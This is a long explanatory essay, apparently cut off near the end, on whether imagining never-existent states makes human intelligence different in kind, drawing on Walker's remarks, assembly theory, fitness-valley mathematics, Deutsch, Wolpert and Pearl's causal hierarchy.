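# Does imagining states of the world that never existed make human intelligence different in kind?

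## What the claim says

People can think about arrangements of the world that have never occurred, such as a bridge over a strait that nobody has yet spanned, and some of these arrangements later come about partly because somebody thought of them. It is an open question in the philosophy of mind whether this ability makes human intelligence different in kind from all other intelligence, or only places humans further along a range that other animals share. Psychologists have studied the question through experiments with animals and children, and some physicists have recently taken it up too. A never-actual state is an arrangement of the world that has not occurred up to now, whether or not it could. A hotel on the Moon and a perpetual motion machine are both never-actual, though only the hotel is possible.

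The physicist Sara Walker, who studies the origin of life at Arizona State University and the Santa Fe Institute, made the claim briefly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sara Walker* (2021). When Fridman asked whether she has a choice about what happens next, she answered by talking about imagination, which she regards as a physical thing like any other. For centuries, she said, people imagined flying machines and rockets that they could not yet build, and the machines existed only in minds and drawings. Rockets now exist in part because people could imagine them. She concluded more generally that some things have never physically existed in the universe, but people can imagine that they might and then cause them to exist, "maybe individually or collectively".

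The example is slightly too broad. Chinese armies fired small gunpowder rockets by about the thirteenth century, but powered aeroplanes and rockets that could reach space did not exist until the twentieth. Walker's word "collectively" also matters, because the people who drew such machines were seldom the ones who built them. Leonardo da Vinci sketched machines with flapping wings in the late fifteenth century, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

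Walker then contrasted human intelligence and the "AI that we wanna build" with what she calls biological intelligence, which depends completely on what it has encountered in the past. She does not define biological intelligence, but she most likely means the sort of problem-solving that a lineage does through natural selection, in which variants that worked remain and the others vanish. She went on to say that something happened with the neural architectures (the ways in which nerve cells connect) that evolved in multicellular organisms, and that these systems can imagine things outside their own past. Her first contrast seems to group crows and chimpanzees with bacteria, but her later focus on nervous systems may well group crows with humans.

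Her exact words are less certain than the idea, because the record is an automatic transcription and its versions differ. In one Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, these nervous systems imagine things that "haven't happened, aren't on their timeline"; in another, they imagine things that "haven't happened on their timeline". This small difference in wording changes the meaning. A Spaniard who imagined a long rope suspension bridge in 1500 would have imagined something outside his own timeline, but Inca builders already had such bridges. Only the first, stricter wording, which requires that the thing has not happened at all, fits the rocket. Walker also requires consistency with the laws of physics. This makes better sense as a limit on what people can bring about than on what they can imagine, since inventors have imagined perpetual motion machines for centuries and tried to patent them.

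Walker does not claim that humans differ in kind from everything else. She interrupts the rocket example to add that another physical system could do the same and that the ability is "not special to humans", and earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview she describes herself as "not a human centric thinker". She also calls human intelligence only "a little bit different" from biological intelligence, which suggests a difference of degree, although her statement that biological intelligence rests completely on the past sounds absolute. Her remarks were unscripted and can be read either way. She returned to the subject in a 2022 debate with her collaborator, the chemist Lee Cronin. The Lex Fridman Podcast outline of that debate gives about fifteen minutes to "Free will and imagination". Summify's *Alien Debate*, a machine-made digest of the debate, again describes imagination as conceiving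 what has never existed and bringing it into being. The digest is poor evidence of the speakers' wording, but it suggests that the 2021 remark was not a passing thought.

### Four statements in one

The strong version of the claim runs together four statements, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others:

1. Humans represent never-actual states.
2. These representations go beyond anything that the individual or its lineage has met.
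3. Representing such a state helps to bring it about.
4. No other complex system does all of this.

A representation here is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and guides behaviour when that thing is absent. Leonardo's idea of a flying machine meets all three conditions. It stood for a machine, was wrong about whether human muscles could beat the wings hard enough, and guided his drawing when no such machine was present. The metal strip in an old thermostat can also give a wrong reading, but it fails the third condition because it controls the boiler only by the current temperature around it.

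The mention of lineage deals with cases like the garden spider, which spins its first web without having seen one. Its ancestors spun such webs, and natural selection shaped the behaviour in them. An animal that expects food tomorrow at a spot where it has often fed may be representing a never-actual state, since tomorrow's meal has not happened yet, but the meal it expects is just like the meals it remembers. Many animals could therefore represent never-actual states, as humans do, even if no other animal represents states as far from its experience.

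People might also imagine things far beyond their experience without this having any effect. For example, engineers might have arrived at the space rocket anyway by improving fireworks in small steps, while the drawings and novels were just entertainment. In that case, people would still have imagined space rockets before any existed, but imagining them would not have helped anyone build one.

The comparison with other systems is the easiest of the four statements to refute, since a single counterexample is enough. It covers much more than animals, because a complex system is one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts, such as a cell, an ecosystem or the weather. The comparison is about what such systems do now, so it is compatible with Walker's caveat that other physical systems could do the same.

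Another problem with the words "all of this" is that only the combination might be unique to humans. Each ingredient might exist elsewhere, such as foresight in some bird and novelty in evolution. Every species has a unique combination of traits, so the human one is worth arguing about only if it achieves something that the ingredients do not achieve separately.

### Snowflakes and new species

A shorter version of the claim, that humans bring about things that never existed, does not distinguish humans from the rest of nature. As a snow crystal grows, the temperature and humidity along its path shape each branch. No two crystals take quite the same path, so a large branched crystal has almost certainly never had an exact double. A winter storm produces billions of such new crystals. Every new species is also something that did not exist before.

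Walker's own discussion of chemistry helps explain why novelty is so common. She points out in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the universe does not have the resources to make every possible protein 200 amino acids long. Living things build proteins mostly from twenty amino acids, so there are 20²⁰⁰ possible chains of that length, or roughly 10²⁶⁰, while the observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms. When possibilities outnumber actual things by this much, almost anything complicated that forms without a template will be new in its details.

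One way to fix the claim is to require a new type of thing, not just a new individual. This excludes the snowflake, which is one more six-armed ice crystal, but includes the first aeroplane. However, new species can also meet this requirement. The first flying insects were as new a type of thing as the first aeroplane, and nobody had thought of them beforehand.

Walker's remarks on proteins suggest another repair. She says that a particular protein can be highly abundant only if some system has knowledge of it and can build it. This condition excludes snowflakes, which form without any stored pattern, and includes mass-produced rockets. It also includes the flying insect, whose cells carry the instructions for its proteins and make those proteins in large numbers.

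Nothing represented snowflakes or new species before the first ones existed. A genome comes to hold instructions for wings only through ancestors that lived and bred with wings or their forerunners. Aeroplanes, by contrast, were drawn before any existed. Walker's example therefore depends largely on the order of events, since weather and evolution would qualify alongside humans if no earlier representation were required. It also depends largely on the supposition that the drawing contributed to the machine, because otherwise the two would be unconnected facts about what humans do.

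Whether an imagined thing counts as new depends on how detailed the description is, as it does for snowflakes. In full detail, every thought about the future, even one about tomorrow's breakfast, concerns something that has never happened. Described loosely enough, hardly anything is new. A space rocket, for example, is a tube with fire coming out of one end. What somebody imagined must also match what somebody later built at some level of detail, and the match is often poor. Leonardo's flapping machine never flew, and the Wright brothers' aircraft had fixed wings and a petrol engine. His drawing represents their aircraft only under a description as broad as "a machine that carries a person through the air". Anyone who credits the drawing with helping to produce the aircraft has to say which description they mean.

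### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Writers on imagination often call it counterfactual thinking, and the word "counterfactual" has at least three uses. In the use most worth keeping, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as "if the driver had braked, the dog would have lived."

Some writers extend the word to possible futures, as when the driver sees the dog and thinks that it will live if she brakes. The outcome is still open, and she can change it by acting on the thought. A better name for this is prospection, which means representing possible futures in order to act on them.

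The physicist Chiara Marletto uses "counterfactual" in yet another way in Nautilus' *Our Little Life Is Rounded with Possibility* (2021). She helped develop constructor theory, a proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. Her counterfactuals are facts about what anyone or anything could make happen. For example, a perpetual motion machine is impossible, while a steam engine was possible long before anybody built one. A computer that displays nothing but zeroes counts as a computer only because it could run other programs. Marletto also imagines a space mission that leaves a volume of William Blake's poems in a steel box on a distant planet, where the words remain readable even if nobody ever opens the box.

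Such facts do not depend on anyone thinking of them. Rockets were possible in the age of the dinosaurs, when presumably nothing on Earth had any idea of a rocket. Walker's passing use of "counterfactual" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview is close to Marletto's. She is talking about physical possibility, not what people imagine, when she complains that physics can derive a sequence of events from an initial condition but does not deal with the fact that other things could have happened. She likens that fact to "a counterfactual property".

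These meanings apply differently to the four statements. A person represents a never-actual state both when she imagines that Napoleon won at Waterloo and when she imagines a railway that her town might build. Walker's example is like the railway, since the people who drew rockets were imagining a possible future, not revising the past. The statement that human representations go beyond experience also concerns a possible future when it is applied to the rockets.

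The claim that imagining rockets helped to bring them about is counterfactual in the strict sense. It implies that if nobody had imagined rockets, there would have been none, or they would have come later or in another form. Leonardo and his successors did not need to consider that counterfactual, but anyone who wants to test the causal claim does. The claim also presupposes that rockets are possible in Marletto's sense, because no amount of imagining will produce a perpetual motion machine.

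Comparing humans with other systems requires only that "imagining" mean the same thing for each. An animal that plans for tomorrow but never considers how yesterday could have gone otherwise would have prospection without counterfactual thought. If merely being able to enter a physical state counted as imagining it, a computer with a memory full of zeroes might already count as imagining as much as its programmer does.

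### Kind, degree and threshold

Two systems differ in degree when both have a capacity but one has more of it, and in kind when one has a capacity the other lacks. In a threshold effect, a gradual change in an underlying quantity abruptly changes what a system can do.

A pan of water on a stove illustrates all of these. Water at 80 °C and water at 20 °C differ in degree, since both can warm a cold spoon but the hotter water can warm it more. If the cook keeps the flame steady, the water boils at about 100 °C at sea level. Steam expands to fill whatever space it enters, which liquid water cannot do, so in that respect the two differ in kind. The cook added only heat, so this difference in kind came about through a threshold effect. Pebbles in a pan on the next ring would also warm up, but no amount of heat from a kitchen stove would boil them.

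The answers "kind" and "threshold" are compatible, because a difference in kind describes how two systems compare, and a threshold effect is one way such a difference can arise. For example, the human brain could, in principle, have enlarged slowly until it gained an ability that no other primate has.

Whether the difference is one of kind also depends on how the capacity is described. A boiling pan and a drying puddle differ only in degree if the capacity is giving off vapour, since both do it. They differ in kind if the capacity is forming bubbles of vapour throughout the liquid, and both descriptions are accurate. Similarly, humans plausibly share the broad capacity to represent what is absent with any animal that remembers where it hid its food, but representing a type of machine that has never existed is a narrower capacity. One can usually get a difference in kind by narrowing the description,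 or a continuum by widening it. Descriptions should therefore be judged by whether they explain anything further, as the expansion of steam explains why an engine runs.

One clear case of a crow that imagined a new type of tool and then made it would refute the statement that no other system does this. Repeated failures to find such a crow would only make the statement more likely, since the experimenters might have set the wrong task. There could still be a threshold effect if other animals showed faint traces of the ability, as long as those traces never led to the making of anything new. Water, similarly, has a boiling point even though puddles evaporate below it. A threshold is the easiest way to reconcile Walker's "a little bit different" with her "completely", because a modest change in how nerve cells connect could have produced an ability that lineages without nervous systems lack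 entirely.

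## The case that thought reaches what evolution cannot

If imagination makes human intelligence different in kind, people should be able to bring about, by thinking, things that evolution could never have produced. Walker, Marletto and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who collaborates with Marletto, have each supplied part of an argument that such things exist. The argument starts from the fact that far more things are possible than ever come to exist.

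### Almost nothing possible exists

Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin are the best-known advocates of assembly theory, a proposal to describe objects by the steps needed to build them. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023), which Walker and Cronin co-wrote, defines the theory's main quantity, the assembly index, as the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object from basic parts. Each step joins two things, and anything made earlier can be reused. Some researchers hope to detect life by measuring the assembly index of molecules.

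The word ABRACADABRA has an assembly index of 7, which means that building it from the letters A, B, R, C and D takes at least seven joins when pieces already made can be reused. Three joins make AB, ABR and then ABRA. Three more add C, A and D one at a time to make ABRACAD, and the seventh attaches a second copy of ABRA. Adding only single letters would take ten joins. Seven is the minimum because every stretch of two or more letters that occurs twice in the word lies inside ABRA.

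The index also depends on the rules for joining, which *Assembly Spaces* (2026) calls joining operations and treats as constraints specific to each material. LEVEL, for example, takes four joins under the rules above but only three if the builder may reverse a piece without counting it as a join. For molecules, the usual basic parts are chemical bonds. There are no agreed parts and rules for an aeroplane, so extending the theory to technology is still partly an analogy.

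The number of possible objects grows very quickly. Suppose someone starts with five letters and in each round joins every string to every other and to itself, keeping the old ones. There are 30 strings after one round, 780 after two and 488,280 after three. After seven rounds there are about 4 × 10⁸⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although the longest string has only 128 letters. Sharma and colleagues call this kind of growth double exponential, and also unphysical, because real materials restrict what can join to what.

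Growth is slower if the builder makes only one join at a time, as when counting the index. The builder has 25 ordered pairs of letters to choose from for the first join and 121 options for the seventh. Seven joins allow about 2.8 trillion routes, many of which lead to the same string. The number of routes still grows faster than exponentially, because each join adds to the choices for the next.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Walker said that one molecule of every three-dimensional shape possible with the formula of Taxol, a cancer drug, would fill one and a half universes. Taxol has a molecular weight of about 853, which is small compared with a protein. She concluded that chemistry is the first level at which the universe cannot produce every possible object, so which molecules exist depends on history.

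However, Taxol is an awkward example for anyone who sets thought above evolution, because yew trees were making it long before any chemist drew its structure. The size of the space of possible objects shows that some process must favour a few of them, but natural selection is already such a process.

Foresight is also unnecessary for reaching complicated objects. Sharma and colleagues simulated chains that grow by joining. In one version the program joined two chains at random, and in the other it always joined the newest chain to a random one. Over 25 runs of up to 10,000 steps, the second rule reached a higher maximum assembly index but produced a smaller share of the chains on the shortest routes to its products. Always using the newest chain requires no picture of a goal. The researchers acknowledge that they put the selection in by hand, so the simulation shows what a preference can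 do but not how one arises. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, similarly concludes that the theory has merit but provides no new explanation of evolution or natural selection.

*The Physics of Causation* (2026) adds the conjecture that the future is open and causally undetermined, and that objects become discrete only in the present. On this view, a machine that nobody has built is not already a definite item on a list of possibilities. Even if this is true, it applies equally to a species of beetle that has not yet evolved, so it does not give thought any advantage over evolution.

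### Marletto's argument about jumps

Marletto offers a reason why thought might succeed where natural selection fails. She frames it in constructor theory, which Deutsch proposed and the two have developed together. The theory describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a robot on a car assembly line.

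Marletto observes in her Nautilus article that the laws of physics are not designed to preserve complicated things, so rocks wear away and books fall apart. Living things last longer because their cells copy recipes stored in DNA. Some sequences in bacteria have stayed almost the same for more than three billion years. Marletto calls information that can keep itself in existence like this "knowledge", whether or not anybody knows it. Evolution creates knowledge in this sense by variation and natural selection, and thought creates it by guessing and criticising the guesses.

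The Marginalian's *A General Theory of Possibility*, an essay on Marletto's book *The Science of Can and Can't*, quotes her account of how natural selection differs from thinking. Natural selection "cannot perform jumps", because every recipe on the way to a new one must produce an animal that survives long enough to breed. Some useful traits may therefore never appear, because every route to them includes a recipe for an animal that would die too young. But a person can reach a good idea through a series of bad ones, because having a bad idea is rarely fatal. Marletto adds that thinking can stagnate too, especially when dogma stops people from guessing and criticising.

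The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith illustrated the condition with a word game in which the player turns WORD into GENE by changing one letter at a time, and every step must be a word. One solution is WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space* makes the game harder by treating a word's frequency in print as its fitness. The four changes can be made in 24 orders, but a process that moves only to more common words would probably get stuck at WERE, which is far more common than any other word in the set. It might not even leave WORD, which is more common than WORE. A person solving the puzzle can write down GORD, which is not a word, or work backwards from GENE.

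In one version of the game the obstacle is a non-word, which is like a lethal mutation, and in the other it is a rarer word, which is like a mutation that only lowers an organism's chances. Marletto's "never" applies to lethal steps. Biologists use the broader term "fitness valley" for a series of intermediate forms less viable than the forms at either end. Natural selection can sometimes cross a fitness valley, though slowly.

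### How long a crossing takes

In a hypothetical population of a million single-celled organisms that reproduce without sex, a useful trait requires two particular mutations in a fixed order. Each mutation occurs once in 100 million births. With a million births per generation, a cell with the first mutation appears about once every hundred generations. Its descendants usually die out, but one of them may acquire the second mutation before they do.

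Suppose first that the initial mutation is neutral, meaning it neither helps nor harms. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple way to work out the wait. A neutral lineage has a chance of about 1 in T of lasting T generations. If it does, it will have about T members, and so about T² births in which the second mutation could occur. A lineage that lasts 10,000 generations therefore provides about 100 million births, enough to expect one second mutation. Only one in 10,000 lasts that long, and a new lineage starts every hundred generations, so the wait is about a million generations.

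If the first mutation reduces fitness by 1%, selection keeps the lineage from growing much beyond a hundred members. About one lineage in a hundred reaches that size, and it produces only about 10,000 births, which together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the second mutation. Each lineage thus has a one in a million chance of success, and the wait rises to about a hundred million generations. For population N, mutation rate μ and fitness loss δ, the wait is 1/(Nμ√μ) if the first mutation is neutral and δ/(Nμ²) if it is harmful.

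Durrett and Moseley (2015), in *Spatial Moran Models I. Stochastic Tunneling in the Neutral Case*, state the neutral formula as a theorem for a population of constant size in which all individuals mix freely. The formula holds when N is much larger than 1/√μ (here 10,000) and much smaller than 1/μ (here 100 million), so a population of a million qualifies. The million generations are an average. About a third of such populations would take longer, while some would succeed much earlier.

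Biologists call this process stochastic tunnelling, because the double mutant appears without the single mutants ever taking over. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004), in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, studied it in cells on the way to becoming cancerous. They assumed a finite population that starts without mutants, no mutations back to an earlier type, and a mutation rate much smaller than 1/N. The example meets the last condition, since its mutation rate of 1 in 100 million is much smaller than 1 in a million. According to Weissman and colleagues, this earlier work covered large populations and both neutral and harmful first mutations.

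The first double mutant may still die out by chance. If the pair of mutations gives a 1% advantage, only about one double mutant in a hundred founds a lasting lineage. The waits for a double mutant that goes on to take over are much longer, as shown below using the formulas of Weissman and colleagues. The last row assumes the first mutation alone is lethal, so a single birth must supply both.

| Effect of the first mutation alone | Generations until a double mutant first appears | Generations until one appears that takes over |
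|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 1 million | 10 million |
| Costs 1% of fitness | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Lethal | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

The neutral wait rises only tenfold because a lucky lineage can grow larger and produce several double mutants, which gives it repeated chances. Ten billion generations is a little over a million years for bacteria that divide every hour, but more than twice the age of the Earth for an animal that breeds once a year.

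Marletto's "cannot" is thus slightly too strong for a single lethal step, since both mutations can occur at once, but it is close to the truth for a route with several such steps. Each additional mutation that must occur in the same birth multiplies the wait by 100 million. A trait that needed three at once would take this population about 10¹⁸ generations to appear. Bacteria that divide every hour would have had only about 3.5 × 10¹³ generations in four billion years, although a much larger population would make up some of the difference.

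### Other ways across

The example leaves out several things that speed up evolution. If either mutation can come first, twice as many lineages can lead to the double mutant and the wait halves. With more mutations, the number of possible orders rises sharply. Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues (2010), in *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys*, found that populations cross sooner when mutations can occur in any order. Their formulas require a mutation rate far below 1/N², which this example does not satisfy, but the advantage of having more routes does not depend on that condition.

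Population size affects how evolution crosses fitness valleys. Large populations supply more mutants, and Weissman and colleagues calculate that they can cross even wide valleys quickly if the intermediate forms are nearly neutral. In very small populations, chance can outweigh a slight disadvantage, so a harmful mutation may spread to every member and the population can continue from there. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019), a mathematical study, reports that one crossing of this kind is enough to make high-fitness forms widely accessible when fitness values are random. Real fitness landscapes are not random, and biologists know little about their typical shape.

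Sex provides another route. One parent may carry the first mutation and the other parent the second, and their offspring can inherit both without either lineage waiting for another mutation. This works best if both single mutants are already fairly common. Mating can also separate the two mutations in the next generation, so sex does not always help.

Evolution also reuses old parts, much as the builder of ABRACADABRA reuses ABRA. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, one copy can keep doing its old job while the other accumulates changes that would otherwise have been harmful, so a lineage can evolve a new function with less loss of fitness along the way. Several of the proteins that make the lens of an animal's eye transparent are, or descend from, enzymes that did other work in the cell.

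Arguments that evolution cannot produce something have therefore often failed. Durrett and Moseley mention that Durrett and a colleague used the mathematics of waiting times to expose flaws in the biochemist Michael Behe's case for intelligent design. Marletto's argument differs from Behe's in that she accepts that evolution built living things and claims only that it leaves some possibilities unreached. But she still needs examples of valuable forms that can be reached only through lethal intermediates. Such forms probably exist, given how many forms are possible, but it is hard to identify one and rule out every viable route to it.

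Thinking takes work too. A biologist who knew which two mutations were needed could edit them into a cell within weeks. But a gene 1,000 letters long has about 4.5 million possible pairs of single-letter changes, and if she had no idea what they did, she would have to search, as evolution does. A theory of how the protein works would let her discard most pairs without making them. The advantage of thought over evolution thus depends on how easily and accurately people can criticise their guesses, as well as on their freedom to guess badly.

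### New things made from old parts

Walker's later work seems hard to reconcile with her 2021 claim that people can imagine things outside their own past and then cause them to exist. Sharma and colleagues hold that objects "can be built only from parts that already exist", so each discovery depends on earlier ones. In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Walker likewise said that things come about along "historically contingent pathways". It seems to follow that any new object must be only a few joins away from what already exists, which would make people as tied to the past as bacteria are.

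The conflict is real if imagination is supposed to free people from the past altogether. Nobody in the Bronze Age could have built a television, however clearly they imagined one, because they lacked the glass tubes, the electricity supply and the tools to make either. Imagination also seems to work largely with old material, such as the man and the horse that are combined in a centaur.

However, something can be only a few joins away and still be very hard to reach. The double mutant whose first mutation is harmful is only two changes away from an existing organism, yet it would need about 10 billion generations to take over a population of a million. The biologist starts from the same organism and makes the same two changes, but she can reach the result much sooner because she makes the first change for the sake of the second, whereas in evolution the first change has to survive without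 any help from the second.

A stone arch shows the same thing. The two halves of an arch fall down unless they meet, so masons first build a wooden frame to hold the stones and remove it once the arch can stand. The materials are familiar, and each stage is a small step from the one before. The frame is useless as a bridge, and the masons build it only because they have the finished arch in mind. Evolution can also produce structures that once depended on a support that later disappeared, but only if the support was useful at the time, or at least harmless enough to persist.

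On this reading, Walker's two positions are consistent. Physical objects come from existing parts by small steps, and imagination affects which steps people take. The mason and the biologist take steps of the usual length, so it would be misleading to say that imagination "only shortens the steps." Imagination lets them avoid the waiting and continue through stages where every intermediate form is worthless or lethal. Where the intermediate forms are useful, as with a gradually improving cooking pot, imagining the final form may help very little.

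Marletto's argument distinguishes learning within a lifetime from natural selection, which groups humans with other animals that learn. A rat that presses the wrong lever gets no food but lives to try another, so its learning also passes through failures that would end a lineage if they were lethal mutations, and it need not imagine anything. Deutsch has an argument that would separate the mason from the rat.

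### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they could in principle understand anything that can be understood. He also argues that any transformation the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. If people can create any such knowledge, they could in principle build any physically possible machine. On his account, other animals cannot create explanations, however clever their behaviour.

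Deutsch thinks universality of this kind comes all at once, because it has done so in simpler systems. Roman numerals need new signs or conventions as numbers grow, but ten digits whose value depends on their place can express every whole number. Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine, could tabulate only certain kinds of mathematical function. His later design, the Analytical Engine, could choose its next operation according to earlier results, and with enough memory it could have carried out any computation. Universal computers may differ enormously in speed and memory, but they can all compute the same kinds of things. Small improvements can lead up to universality, but a system that crosses that threshold differs in kind from those below it.

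Deutsch extends this to minds. A brain is a physical system, and he holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The mind of a more intelligent alien would therefore amount to a program that people could run, or work through by hand with enough paper and time. He also argues that believing in a part of the world beyond all human explanation is no better than believing in the supernatural. If inexplicable things lay outside the region people can understand, they could affect events inside it, and explanations there would fail as well.

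The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to explaining. With enough external memory, a chimpanzee's brain might have the hardware for universal computation too, so the difference between people and chimpanzees must lie in the program. Nobody knows what that program is, so nobody can show that it is universal the way mathematicians can show that a computer is. Someone could also work through an alien's thoughts step by step on paper without understanding them, just as a clerk can follow rules for arranging symbols in a language he cannot read.

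David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that human thought is unlimited in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He argues that because brains use far more energy for their weight than most organs, natural selection should have given people little more intelligence than they needed for hunting and gathering. He notes that working memory holds only about seven items. Writing, mathematics and computers have greatly extended human abilities, but they may only enlarge the kinds of ability people already had, without adding new ones. If so, people could have blind spots that no effort would reveal.

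Some of Wolpert's evidence is weaker than the rest. He observes that every other species whose abilities people can judge cannot grasp all of physical reality, and infers by a simple rule of statistics that humans probably cannot either. But the same rule would have predicted that no species would ever do calculus. The argument from cost has a similar problem, since humans developed quantum physics even though hunting and gathering did not require it. Wolpert recognises this puzzle and suggests that feedback between tools and culture explains it.

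Wolpert also appeals to computer science. Mathematicians define an oracle as an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of a certain kind, including some that no ordinary computer can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. A computer with such an oracle can solve problems that one without it cannot, and for every oracle there is a stronger one. He infers that wherever human minds stand in this hierarchy, more powerful minds are conceivable.

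Deutsch could reply that nobody has found a physical process that works as an oracle. If the laws of physics forbid oracles, the aliens lack them too, and the limit comes from physics rather than from human minds. He could also accept that tools add no new kinds of ability, because a universal system needs only more memory and speed.

This reply is less effective against Wolpert's point about the form of mathematics. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite sequences of symbols, and Wolpert suspects that this reflects the people who do mathematics more than it reflects reality. Deutsch could answer that finite sequences of symbols are enough to program a universal computer, and so to simulate any finite physical system. But this again shows only that people could compute what such a system does, and Wolpert doubts whether they could understand it. A person with the kind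 of blind spot Wolpert describes would find the world just as explicable as Deutsch does, because the missing ideas would not occur to her.

Neither position is easy to test, but Walker's claim does not require the stronger one. People who could never grasp some parts of reality could still imagine a bridge nobody had built, then build it. Even Wolpert grants that no other species on Earth has developed science as sophisticated as humans have, though he suggests that the gap might be tiny compared with everything humans will never understand. The comparison with other animals depends on whether they can represent new possibilities at all, which a limit on human understanding would not settle.

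## The case that counterfactual reasoning is a separate level of thought

Deutsch's argument implies that some program in the brain separates people from chimpanzees, but he cannot say how it works. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more exact proposal. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, for methods of reasoning about probability and causes. He thinks human intelligence is most distinguished by the ability to work out what would have happened if something had been different.

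### Seeing, doing and imagining

In their 2018 popular book *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie sort questions about cause and effect into three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means noticing which things go together, as an owl does when it judges where a running rat will be a moment later. Doing means predicting the result of a deliberate change, such as taking an aspirin for a headache. Imagining means working out what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether the headache would have passed without the aspirin.

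Questions at these levels can have very different answers about the same drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. All resistant patients who take a certain drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have.

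In the records, 74% of treated patients survived but only 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks excellent. Yet if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it. The records are misleading because doctors chose patients whom the drug would help. At the level of imagining, we can ask what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, since hardly any of them were resistant.

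Pearl's notation distinguishes these questions. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that we observe x, here the 74% survival rate among people who took the drug. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody makes x happen, here 25%. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened, here 2%.

Pearl and Mackenzie place most animals, along with the machine-learning programs of the time, at the level of seeing. A few species show signs of doing, if they design their tools for a purpose rather than copy them from their ancestors. But even a good tool user may not know why its tool works or what to do when it fails, which would require imagining. As far as Pearl and Mackenzie can tell, only humans learn by asking how things might have been different.

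Pearl and Mackenzie's main evidence is the speed of human invention. Eagles and owls evolved superb eyesight over millions of years but never made spectacles or telescopes, whereas people made both within a few centuries. They cite the Lion Man as an early sign of counterfactual reasoning. This figure with a lion's head and a human body, found in the Stadel cave in south-western Germany, was carved from a mammoth tusk about 40,000 years ago. Earlier people had made beads, flutes and carvings of real animals, but this carver had pictured a creature that never existed. Pearl and Mackenzie see the figure as the forerunner of the microscope and the aeroplane, which people also imagined before they built them. They borrow the example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues in *Sapiens* that shared belief in imaginary things allowed large groups of strangers to trust one another.

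The Lion Man may not be the oldest such image. A cave painting on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi seems to show hunters who are part human and part animal, and archaeologists have since dated it to more than 43,000 years ago. Such finds also don't show when the ability began, because people could have told stories about lion-headed men for a hundred thousand years without carving one in anything that lasts. Pearl admits that he cannot prove the evolutionary part of his claim, but he says he can prove mathematically that the levels are fundamentally different.

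### How to compute a counterfactual

Pearl's method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes. Bareinboim and colleagues define such a model by four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; a function that calculates each explained variable from its causes; and a probability for every combination of background values.

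Suppose that a gardener gives a tomato plant X scoops of feed and the plant grows Y centimetres over the next week. The equation is Y = 2X + U. Each scoop adds two centimetres, and U stands for everything else, such as the soil and the sunshine. One plant got a single scoop and grew three centimetres. To find out how much it would have grown without any feed, the gardener takes three steps:

1. She infers the background conditions. Since X = 1 and Y = 3, U must be 1.
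2. She changes the cause. She sets X to 0, whatever her reasons for feeding the plant were, and leaves U at 1.
3. She recomputes the outcome. Y = 2 × 0 + 1, so the plant would have grown one centimetre.

Because the gardener inferred U from this plant's growth, the answer applies to this plant in particular. If U averages 2 across the garden, unfed plants grow two centimetres on average, which is the best prediction for an unfed plant that the gardener knows nothing else about. But this plant's growth shows that its conditions were worse than average.

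Pearl and Mackenzie apply the same steps without numbers to a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, and two soldiers who never miss and never fire without a command both shoot. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had refused. His death shows that the captain gave the signal. If one soldier had held his fire and the signal had not changed, the other would still have shot and the prisoner would still have died. A reporter who had only records of executions could not work this out, because in every recorded case either everyone acted or nobody did.

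### Why experiments are not enough

The drug records were misleading because doctors chose who got the drug. An experimenter can avoid this by tossing a coin for each patient. But even a very large experiment does not necessarily show what would have happened to individual patients.

Let X and U be independent variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. X = 1 means that a patient takes a pill, U is a trait that nobody can measure, and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. In model A, Y = U, so the pill has no effect on anyone. In model B, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ, so the pill cures every patient with U = 0 and prevents the recovery of every patient with U = 1. Each row below describes a quarter of the patients.

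| X (pill) | U (hidden trait) | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher sees only X and Y. In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs in a quarter of the patients. Half the patients recover in either model, whether she gives the pill to everybody or to nobody. She therefore can't tell the models apart with a trial of this sort, however many patients take part.

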